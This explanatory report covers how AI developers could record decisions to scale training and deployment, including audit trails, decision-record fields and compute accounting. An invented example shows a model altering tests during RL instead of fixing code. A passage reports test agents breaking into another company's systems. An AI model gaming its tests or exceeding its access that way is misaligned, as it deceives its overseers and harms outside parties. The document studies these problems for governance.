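# Recording AI Developers' Decisions to Scale Training and Deployment: Method, Audit and Evidence

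## What scaling decisions are and why anyone would record them

A scaling decision is an AI developer's decision to increase a model's training compute, its training data, or the number of people and systems that can use it. A decision record is a dated entry that states what the developer decided, who made the decision, what evidence they relied on, what objections were raised, and what happened afterwards. Most companies keep some trace of these decisions in minutes, email and chat. The proposal to record them deliberately, in a form that someone else can later judge, grew out of documents that researchers began designing in 2018 to describe datasets and models.

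Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. An example of a compute decision would be a head of research approving a model that needs ten times as much compute as its $10^{25}$ FLOP predecessor. In a data decision, a manager might grant an exception so that a team can add several million scanned books to the training set, even though the company's lawyers cannot settle who owns the rights. Deployment decisions widen access to a model. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023), the company first gave GPT-4V, a version of its GPT-4 model that accepts images, to a limited set of early users, including Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. The broad release came later, so somebody at OpenAI decided to widen access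 at least twice.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists all three kinds of decision among the events that a developer of foundation models (large models that others adapt) should log. The list includes approvals to start large-scale training, waivers for particular data sources, and release decisions that set which versions are released and under which licences.

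Developers make these decisions at different points in a model's life. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, often with code and images. Most of the training data is used at this stage. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it according to scores for its attempts. RL runs also use compute, and a developer may carry out many of them on one pretrained model, so a single decision seldom approves all of a model's training. Internal deployment is use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. It counts as scaling because more people and systems can use the model, even if nobody outside the company knows about it.

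### The documents behind the idea

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows a form from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The creators of a dataset answer questions in prose about why they made it and who paid, what it contains, how they collected it and whether the people in it consented, how they cleaned it, and which uses suit it. The completed sheet describes a finished dataset, but Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read every question before collecting anything. They also opposed automating the answers, because someone who has to think an answer through may change course. One question, whether an ethics board reviewed the collection and with what outcome, comes close to recording the decision itself. Gebru and colleagues also say that a datasheet is not a tool for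 tracking provenance or versions and does not prove what a dataset contains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the datasheet to record the reasons for data-handling choices, such as why a team filled gaps with the most common value instead of deleting the incomplete entries.

IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) adapted the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer declares that its product meets a standard, often on the strength of its own tests. A FactSheet covers a finished AI service that customers call over the internet, which may contain several models. It is mainly a description, but it also records some history, because the supplier may add test results but never remove them, and any change to the service requires a new version of the sheet. Arnold and colleagues also wanted users and regulators to be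 able to establish which version of the service ran on a given past date, how often the supplier had retrained it, and what triggered the retraining. A trigger is close to a reason for the decision to retrain, but it doesn't identify who made that decision. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) linked facts to people, at least by role. After making FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, Richards and colleagues advised collecting facts from each person as that person did the work, including the validator, an independent tester who must approve a model before it is used and can refuse to do so.

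The model card became better known than the FactSheet. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a released model, giving its intended uses, uses to avoid, caveats, and test results broken down by groups such as age and sex. The papers on model cards and datasheets have each drawn more than 2,000 citations, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face has adopted the card, as *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes. A model card describes a finished model and comes after the decision. Mitchell and colleagues intend it for models that have already passed a "careful review", which found that the likely good of releasing or using the model exceeds the likely harm. The template has no section for that review, and the closest it comes is an optional line under ethical considerations where a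 developer might mention an external board.

Their own sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows this gap. It includes the developers (researchers at Google and the University of Toronto), the version and year (version 1, 2018), and four overall error rates between 0.04 and 0.14. The accompanying results also show a much higher false discovery rate for older men, meaning that an unusually large share of the older men whom the program marks as smiling are not. The card does not record who judged an error rate of 0.14 good enough, for which product, or on what date, or whether a colleague thought the result for older men should hold up the release. This classifier was a demonstration, and perhaps nobody had to approve anything. But a company could complete the same template for a product with millions of users and still leave out this information.

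Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, took up the smile detector again and walked it through an internal audit at an imaginary company. A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit during development, before launch, in five stages:

- Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, which of the company's declared principles apply, and whom it might harm.
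- Mapping: they record who worked on which part, and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
- Artifact collection: they gather the model card, the datasheet and the design documents, and may require the product team to write whatever is missing.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the declared principles and, with the engineers, draw up a plan for fixing what they found.

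In the example, the client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. Testing shows that the smile detector works worse for some groups. The company might then retrain it on more varied faces before considering deployment, and add an opt-in screen and a privacy notice. It could approve the product once those conditions are met. In a parallel example, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, the audit may stall or end the project.

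This procedure records the decision, whereas the cards and sheets describe the thing itself. It produces what Raji and colleagues call an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the file that medical device makers must keep. The file collects documents from every stage so that a later reader can reconstruct "key decisions and events". Arnold and colleagues had already found a precedent in ordinary software, a questionnaire called the Software Review and Certification Record. Named signatories approve it before the release decision. The audit is too narrow for scaling decisions, though. Its worked cases are product launches, not training runs, and Raji and colleagues leave open how a company chooses which systems to audit.

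"System card" has meant several things. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a card for ordinary users. The first one explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a feed. The card is purely descriptive, and Meta acknowledged that it needs continual updating because such systems change constantly. Within weeks, *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used the same name for a scorecard of audit results on systems that help governments make decisions. Developers of the largest models now generally use the term for a release document that covers a model together with its safeguards, tests and remaining risks.

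OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is an early example. It combines an account of the model's safety problems with a "high-level overview" of how the company prepared the release. OpenAI says it had been working on the model and its deployment plan since the previous August, and calls the deployment "a balance" between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from use. That passage does not identify who decided on that balance. OpenAI had also been preparing the deployment for about seven months before the public could read about it, which shows how late a release document comes.

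Later system cards report more about the release decision. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, an essay on several developers' release documents, describes how OpenAI's card for GPT-4o tied release to a rule in its safety framework that bars releasing a model whose risk stays high after safeguards. The card for o3 and o4-mini reported that an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, had found that the models reached no high-risk threshold. Anthropic's Claude 4 card gave the safety standard under which the company deployed each model. These cards give the verdict and sometimes name the body that reached it. Samadi objects that the weaker passages give a conclusion but say too little about how it was reached, and that the company writing the card controls what goes in. Ojewale and colleagues regard cards and sheets of every type as snapshots. They want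 approvals and waivers, with their reasons, logged as they happen alongside the technical data.

### Accountability and disclosure

Accountability, as Ojewale and colleagues define it, requires an identifiable actor, some means by which others can question that actor, and the possibility of consequences. The body that asks the questions, such as a board, a regulator or a court, is the forum. Answerability is only the duty to explain a decision. In the invented compute example above, the head of research is the actor. She is answerable to a safety committee of the board if it can require her to explain the larger run, and accountable to it if it can also halt the run or remove her. Raji and colleagues use one word for both, defining accountability as being "responsible or answerable" for a system, but a company can easily accept the duty to explain while nobody has the power to act on a bad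 explanation. A decision record identifies the actor and gives the forum something definite to ask about, but it cannot create a forum or give an existing one any powers.

A company can keep a record without showing it to anyone, so Winecoff and Bogen (2024) separate documentation from transparency in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. Even if a company documents a system completely, it may publish none of that documentation or leave out the most important details.

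Disclosure to a regulator or an auditor is a middle course between keeping a record private and publishing it. Raji and colleagues explain that outside auditors need special access because without it they can usually study only a model's outputs, since companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Arnold and colleagues describe two American procedures in which disclosure works differently. A company that wants to issue shares files registration documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where officials with expertise examine them, comment and expect corrections before investors receive the prospectus. An environmental impact statement, which the law requires before large construction projects start, goes to federal agencies and also to the public, so anybody can read the reasoning while there is still time to object.

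Publishing the full record of a scaling decision could expose trade secrets or details that help an attacker. But if the developer discloses it confidentially to a regulator, the public has to trust that the regulator asked good questions.

### What the records are supposed to achieve

Proponents claim that such records improve decisions as they are made, help people reconstruct them after a failure, and let outsiders check them. There is little evidence that they improve decisions. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study of 23 practitioners, some of whom received a dataset with its documentation while the rest received only the dataset. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted, though the others often recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them. People in both groups had difficulty turning their concerns into a plan. The study gives some support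 to the idea that documents direct attention, but very little to the idea that they change what people do. The participants were also reading someone else's document about data, which is very different from writing down one's own reasons for a training run.

The claim that records help people reconstruct decisions later has stronger support. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which version was live, who had approved it and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many companies, they argue, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The studies that Winecoff and Bogen collected also indicate that developers forget what they did not write down, and that piecing it together afterwards is slow and prone to error.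 An honest record of a bad decision is useful to an investigator even if keeping the record did nothing to improve the decision.

Outsiders who check these documents rely on the honesty of the people who write them. Raji and colleagues expected internal audits to produce material that third parties could use. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they thought standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

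The main doubt about recording scaling decisions is that a company can produce documents without changing any decision. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and found that only eight came with empirical evidence to guide their design, use or evaluation. They call the direct evidence that documentation improves governance "limited". They report that some staff copy text from another system's documents, leave questions blank, or write mainly because compliance requires it. Raji and colleagues see the same danger in their own proposal, because internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit and the audit can become "reputation management". In response, they point to aviation and medicine, where auditable design procedures accompanied large gains in safety. That is a fair point, but those industries also have outside regulators who can keep a product off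 the market, so it is hard to tell how much the documentation contributed. Raji and colleagues call internal audits one part of a broader system of required checks.

How much the doubt matters depends on when the company writes the entry and what it is willing to include. An entry written afterwards to justify a choice cannot have improved that choice, though it may still give an investigator a name and a date. Writing the entry beforehand, with the objections included, at least gives someone a chance to stop. A reader can also check whether the file contains any decisions not to proceed, such as a postponed run or a refused dataset. A file with only approvals could come from a careful company whose staff propose only sound plans, or from one that approves everything.

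## What a decision record should contain

Two proposals from 2026 describe the contents of such an entry in most detail. Ojewale and colleagues add human decisions to the log that training software already writes automatically. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for every consequential decision at a leading AI developer to carry the name of the person who made it.

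### Two proposals

Ojewale and colleagues define an audit trail by five properties. It covers every stage from collecting data to monitoring the released model, including handovers between organisations. Each entry has a timestamp and a position in the sequence. Nobody can alter an entry without leaving evidence of the change. All entries follow a fixed structure, so auditors with permission can search them. Approvals and other human decisions are recorded as separate entries.

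For pretraining, the record would contain the source, collection method and licence of each part of the training data, the rules for filtering it, and the version of the dataset used in the run. It would also contain enough of the training settings for someone to repeat the run, and the test results used to justify release. The developer would log approval to start a large run in the same sequence, so that an investigator could see whether the approval came before or after the run began and which version of the data it covered.

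People add three kinds of entry to this trail. An approval permits something, such as using a dataset or widening a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, for example that a licence covers the data. Each entry gives the decision's owner, the reason, the models or datasets concerned, any limits, and links to supporting documents. Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source program that collects these items and stores them beside the technical log. The program shows that logging is feasible when a company adapts and runs an existing model, which is a much smaller job than pretraining one. They leave it to future field experiments to test whether such a log changes anyone's behaviour.

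Their form has no separate place for objections, but Rosenbacke and colleagues give them a prominent one. They divide a decision into five stages and want a record of each: where the evidence came from, any objection someone raised in advance, who made the decision, any remaining chance to halt or reverse it, and the results.

They also set a test for a developer's public account of its own governance, such as its answer to who can stop a training run. The answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer. A developer that has never used or tested its stop can still pass by admitting it. They most value the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. A count of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops may come from vigilant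 supervision or from weak control earlier on.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, OpenAI says its "control room" can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. A complete decision record would also state who may give the order and when an outsider last watched the stop work.

The argument in *Who Can Say No?* rests largely on analogy. Its appendix collects fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the two keys of a nuclear launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that these illustrate the idea but do not show that it transfers to AI. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their list of stages is still useful because it follows from the questions an investigator would have to ask.

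Under the proposal, each decision record has two versions. A supervisor reads the full record, and the public reads a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. The developer may withhold other details from the summary for a stated reason and period, but it may not hide that the record exists. The summary names anyone who overrode a warning.

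The supervisor they have in mind is an independent team inside the developer, financed by a pooled fund and authorized to halt certain actions. In October 2026 they knew of no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything it did. The closest arrangement came a month later, when OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors access to internal models, code, data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the assessors, METR, will examine the company's largest RL run. This access would let an assessor read a full decision record, if OpenAI keeps one, but would not by itself give the assessor authority to halt the run.

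### The fields and the reason for each

Together, the two proposals provide most of a usable form. Two official documents fill some of the gaps. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists voluntary practices, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits its signatories to a written report on each of their most capable models.

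- The decision and its size. The entry gives the figures before and after the change, in stated units. "A larger run" could mean 5% larger or five times larger.
- The trigger. This is whatever prompted the request, including commercial reasons. A reader can then see whether a test result or a launch date set the timing.
- Options rejected. Neither proposal asks for these, but a reader can judge a choice only against what else was possible, including doing nothing.
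- Evidence. The entry links to dated versions of the test reports and states what nobody has tested. Otherwise, results that arrived later can slip into the justification.
- Expected effects. The UK government suggested that developers predict a model's dangerous capabilities before training starts. Without a prediction, almost any result can pass for the one that everybody wanted.
- Objections and replies. These show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. If there were none, the entry says who had the chance to object and for how long, because silence from people who never saw the proposal means nothing.
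- The owner. Somebody has to be able to answer questions about the decision a year later.
- Conditions for stopping. Under the European code, a company states the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. The UK government wanted risk thresholds specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached them.
- Date of review. A stopping condition has no effect unless someone checks it, so the entry fixes when that will happen.
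- Outcome. The owner adds this later. Comparing it with the expected effects shows how good the company's forecasts are, which matters for the next request.

### An invented example

The company, people and figures in this example are invented. An RL team is training a model to write software. Its run has permission to use $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the team asks for $6 \times 10^{24}$. A poor entry might read:

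> 10 March. Extending RL run 7 after strong results. Safety had no blockers. Leadership is on board.

Even if the note is accurate, it omits how much larger the run became, what the results were, and who in "leadership" agreed. It also doesn't make clear whether "no blockers" means that nobody objected or that somebody objected and was overruled. The note has the same date as the extension, so it may describe a decision that was already in effect.

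The fuller entry dates from 9 March 2026, the day before the run passed its old limit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and size | Raise the limit for RL run 7 on model K from $2 \times 10^{24}$ to $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The model's total training compute rises from $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$. The team had asked for $6 \times 10^{24}$ for the run. Training tasks and tools stay the same. |
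| Trigger | On 4 March the run reached 90% of its limit, and its score on unseen coding tasks was still rising. The product team wants the model by 1 May. |
| Options rejected | End the run at the old limit: the coding score is too low for the product. Grant the full request: too far beyond the last safety test. Wait three weeks for a repaired scoring program: misses 1 May. |
| Evidence | Test report of 5 March. The model solved 52% of unseen coding tasks. It solved 11 of 40 hacking tasks, up from 6 when the run began; our safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 20. In 9 of 200 sampled attempts, it altered the tests instead of fixing the program. Nobody has tested it with internet access. |
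| Expected effects | A coding score of 57–62%, 12–15 hacking tasks, and altered tests in no more than 10 of 200 attempts. |
| Objections and replies | Owen Pratt, evaluation team, 6 March: the scoring program rewards altered tests, so a longer run gives the model more practice at cheating. Repair it first. Reply, 9 March: accepted in part. I have cut the request by $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and added a check every $5 \times 10^{23}$. I will not wait for the repair, because altered tests are still rare. |
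| Owner | Helen Garside, head of research. The review committee advised in favour by four votes to one. |
| Conditions for stopping | The model solves 18 or more of the 40 hacking tasks, or alters the tests in more than 10 of 200 attempts. The engineer on duty can stop the run without permission, and last tested the stop on 2 March. |
| Date of review | 23 March, or at $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if the run gets there sooner. |
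| Outcome, added 19 March | At $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP the model altered the tests in 14 of 200 attempts and solved 13 hacking tasks. The engineer on duty stopped the run. I have ended it, and a restart needs a new entry. |
| Correction, added 24 March | The sample of 5 March contained 12 altered tests, not 9. Reviewers had missed three. |

The size field needs the before and after figures for both the run and the model's total training compute. The run doubles in size but the total grows by only a sixth, so someone who wanted the request to look small could quote only the total.

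The full entry lets a reader judge Garside's decision, though it does not prove that the decision was good. Because the entry records that the main argument against waiting was a launch date, a reader can object that a known fault in the scoring program was reason enough to wait. The entry also shows that Pratt's objection changed the decision, which is the event that Rosenbacke and colleagues most want to count.

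A public summary on their model would state that Garside approved a larger RL run on 9 March, that a colleague challenged it, that she reduced the request, and that an engineer stopped the run ten days later. Competitors and people hoping to misuse the model would learn little from this. But the public could not tell whether the objection was serious or the stopping conditions were sensible, and would have to rely on the judgment of the supervisor who has read the rest of the record.

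### When to write it

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record in place before anyone acts on the decision. They warn against the half-measure of logging a real challenge only afterwards, because such a record shows that dissent was heard but not that it could have changed anything. In the example, Pratt objected three days before Garside decided and four days before the run passed its old limit.

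The European code is looser on this point. Companies that sign it keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they need not keep the records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, asks. A record compiled this way can be accurate, but the people compiling it already know how the decision turned out and that a regulator is interested, and both will affect what they remember as important.

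An emergency stop is an exception to writing the record before acting. An engineer who sees a model attacking another company's computers should halt it first, then write the record and note that she wrote it afterwards.

A decision record should keep the original text and show later corrections beside it. In the example, the true count on 5 March was 12 altered tests in 200 attempts, already over the stopping limit of 10. If somebody had overwritten the 9 with a 12, a later reader would conclude that Garside knowingly broke her own condition by approving the run. With both figures and their dates, the reader sees a counting error that nobody noticed for nineteen days. The code handles updates to its model reports in a similar way, with a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the report changed. Software can make it possible to detect that an entry was silently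 overwritten, but not that an entry is false.

### Which decisions qualify

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of what may be hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions, such as which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make the release close to inevitable. By the launch meeting, the company has spent the money and may have announced the product.

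Developers' formal reviews come at a few large steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. Doubling an RL run would not in itself cross either boundary, since the model stays in research. The UK government's finer list of stages separates continued training, small-scale use such as internal deployment, large-scale release, adding tools or internet access, and irreversible steps such as publishing a model for anyone to download. The invented decision falls under continued training.

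*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats even the rules for deciding whether, how and under what conditions to release a model as an open problem, partly because developers can release models in many ways and partly because the later effects are uncertain.

A developer could still set a workable threshold by requiring a full entry whenever a decision raises compute or data by more than a set fraction, gives a model new users or tools, waives a safety rule, or cannot be undone. The fraction should apply to the running total since the last full entry, because otherwise a team could avoid a full entry by splitting one large increase into several small ones. The developer could check this list against the code's reasons for updating a model report, which include further training after pretraining, access to additional tools, and more computing power for each answer. A rule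 that covered only new models would miss all of these.

Decisions to treat something as unimportant are harder to catch, because nobody meets to make them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the events at OpenAI before July 2026, when AI agents in its tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. Engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A one-line entry in May, with a name and a review date, might have shortened that delay, though it might also have gone unread among thousands of others.

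Logging too much makes the records hard to use. Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous use and monitoring to generate millions of records, which people can only handle with software that filters and summarises them. Machine-written entries take little effort to produce, but human-written ones take time from the people whose judgement the company most needs. Winecoff and Bogen's accounts of copied text and blank answers suggest that staff who had to complete a ten-field form every day would start copying old entries or leaving fields blank. A sensible arrangement would require the full form for decisions above the threshold and a single sentence for the rest, with a periodic check for single-sentence entries that should have had the full form.

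Detailed logs also let managers watch their staff. Ojewale and colleagues say that keeping a log should not legitimise surveillance of workers. They would prefer to store facts about an event than the raw text of messages, and would also record who looks at the log.

### Names, committees and objectors

Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that the owner be a person with defined authority, "not a committee, function, or title", because responsibility spread across a committee tends to disappear. The owner should be senior enough to be meaningfully accountable, and the company must not be able to erase the record of who was responsible by replacing her. The UK government had similarly suggested in 2023 that named individuals be accountable for key decisions, though it proposed that the whole board approve the policy behind them.

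Committees are meant to guard against one person being wrong, hurried or ambitious. Under the European code, executives who run research or products own the risk from their models, an executive without such duties monitors it, and a committee of the board or another independent body oversees both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published policies, also gives credit for both individual and committee roles. Anthropic received 50% for defining who owns each risk and 75% for its protocol on whether to go ahead, but nothing for a risk committee at management level. Its policy at the time, since rewritten, left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. A high score for a written protocol doesn't show that anybody followed it.

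The dispute is smaller than it looks for a decision record, because one entry can name Garside as the decision's owner and include the vote of the committee that advises her. If the company's rules give the decision to a committee, naming one member as the sole decider would falsify the record. The entry should then list how each member voted, and the chair can answer for the group.

A more serious drawback of naming people is that they hide errors that could cost them their jobs. For this reason, organisations that depend on staff reporting mistakes often promise not to punish them for those mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that exposure also distorts decisions, and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. In AI, a head of research might approve whatever is easiest to defend, or make sure that a test that might give an awkward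 result is never run.

Under the proposed standard, reviewers would judge how someone decided rather than how the decision turned out. They would ask whether the decision's owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing, and avoided retaliating against the critic. By that standard, Garside has a fair defence, even though her forecast was wrong. This approach reduces the problem but does not remove it, and a complex failure will not always trace back to one decision or one person.

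Naming people for their decisions but not for their mistakes also helps. Garside's name has to appear, but the reviewers who missed three altered tests can stay anonymous, because a company that shames them will get fewer corrections. This works less well when the decision's owner also made the mistake, and an owner who expects a public review has a strong incentive to describe a bad decision as somebody else's miscount.

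Objectors' names, unlike owners', should stay out of the public summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only the supervisor see them. They want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. Their model is the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without punishment. Withholding Pratt's name from the public would do little to protect him inside the company, because Garside and everyone on a small evaluation team would know he had objected. He also needs a rule against retaliation and someone independent to check, perhaps a year later, whether the people named in the objections field still have their jobs. The European code lists non-retaliation among its signs of a healthy risk culture, but its wording focuses on staff who take information to the authorities, and Pratt wrote only to his head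 of research.

A related difficulty is that outside assessors may be unable to publish what staff tell them in confidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will work. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A developer can therefore easily keep an objection out of a published report if the objection exists only in conversation. If the decision record includes the objection and its date, the assessor can check the employee's account against a document.

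## Recording how much compute a model uses

In the invented entry on RL run 7, Helen Garside put model K's total training compute at $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer has to calculate such a figure, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the hardware, and decide which runs to include. Engineers acting in good faith can easily reach different totals, and because laws now attach duties to particular totals, the difference can determine whether those duties apply.

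### Two ways to count

The count from the model uses a short formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models $N$ counts only the parameters used. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, so it underestimates compute for models trained on very long texts.

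The count from the hardware starts from the machines:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and in large runs it is often below half, because chips wait for data and for each other. Peak speed is easy to get wrong. Nvidia's headline figure for its H100 chip, about 1,979 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format, applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Ordinary training cannot do this, so the right figure is about 989 trillion.

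In 2024 Meta published enough about its model Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Meta also gave 30.84 million H100-hours for this model and a utilisation of 38–43%. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and a utilisation of 40%, the hardware count is

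$$(3.084 \times 10^{7}) \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

The two counts agree to within about 16%, close enough to show that neither contains a gross error, but the gap is about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Perhaps the chip-hours include restarts, tests or later training stages, while the utilisation figure describes the run when it was going smoothly. Readers can't tell from these numbers alone. A decision record should give the active parameters, tokens, chip type, chip-hours and utilisation as well as the total, so that readers can compare the two counts and ask about any gap.

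### An RL run that crosses a legal line

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. Pretraining alone does not bring this model to that threshold.

The developer then runs RL. The model generates 10 trillion tokens while attempting its tasks, which takes two operations per parameter per token because generation has no backward pass. Training on those attempts takes the usual six operations per parameter per token.

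| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.4 \times 10^{13})$ | $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Generating the attempts | $2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Training on the attempts | $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Total | | $1.64 \times 10^{25}$ |

Each RL token takes $8 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP, and pretraining left the model only $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP below the legal threshold. If the developer trains on the attempts as the model writes them, the total crosses the threshold after 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through the run. A company that recorded its pretraining decision but treated RL as routine would have no record of the decision that made the model subject to the law.

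The model exceeds the threshold even without the compute used to generate text, since the total is still $1.44 \times 10^{25}$. But if the developer generated the same 10 trillion tokens and trained only on the best tenth, the total would be $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ with generation and $9.0 \times 10^{24}$, below the threshold, without it. A recital to the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, supports the higher figure. It includes all computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and gives synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

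### What belongs in the total

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the most systematic proposal. It starts from the rule that a developer should count everything it spends on developing a model, including work that the finished model did not strictly need. Developers may leave out free resources that other people have published and work that only reduces risks to society, but they could use either exemption to make a model look smaller.

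| Item | Treatment under the principles | How a developer could exploit an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and rejected versions | Count | Train five versions at $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP each, release the best, and report a fifth of the total. |
| Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers | Count the teacher's training | Spend most of the compute on a teacher that never goes on sale, and report only the student. |
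| Synthetic data | Count | Generate far more text than necessary, keep the best, and report only the training on what is left. |
| Fine-tuning and RL | Count | Stop pretraining just below a threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards. |
| Openly available models and data | Exempt, unless the same developer released them recently | Publish a half-trained model, then treat it as a free starting point. |
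| Work that only reduces risk | Exempt, with a justification that others can audit | Describe training that also makes the model more useful as safety work. |

The invented developer could use the second-last loophole by publishing its pretrained model for anyone to download. If that model counted as a free resource, the developer would report only the $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of RL. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the new project began. A developer could still avoid a six-month rule by waiting seven months after the release to start the new project. The safety exemption would be harder to abuse here, because the developer would have to pass off $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 80% of its RL, as pure risk reduction.

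Casper and colleagues' main real example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than \$6 million. They object that the figure omits the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned by distillation. The example is more complicated than they suggest, because DeepSeek said openly that its figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it built the published R1 on V3's own pretrained base, so adding the full cost of both models would count that pretraining twice. The omission still matters because many readers took the figure for the cost of making such a model from scratch.

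The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended a narrower count in 2024 that leaves out discarded branches and recomputation. Recomputation saves memory by having the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward step, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. Counting the repeated operations would raise the invented model's pretraining from $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.12 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so it would cross the European threshold before RL began, although the model would be no different. Casper and colleagues want to count all the operations the hardware performs.

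If the total is meant to indicate how capable a model is, the Forum has the better case for leaving out recomputation and failed runs from which the developer kept nothing. But if it is meant to show how much a company put into a project, leaving these out gives a false picture. Developers can avoid the choice by listing every item separately in the decision record and giving two totals, one for the computation that shaped the released model and another for the whole project. Separate listing matters most for distillation, because one teacher model may train ten students. Counting the teacher's full compute toward each student could put ten small models over a threshold, while dividing it by ten would let a developer lower each student's total by training more of them. If the entry names the teacher and gives its total compute, readers can decide for themselves how much of it to count.

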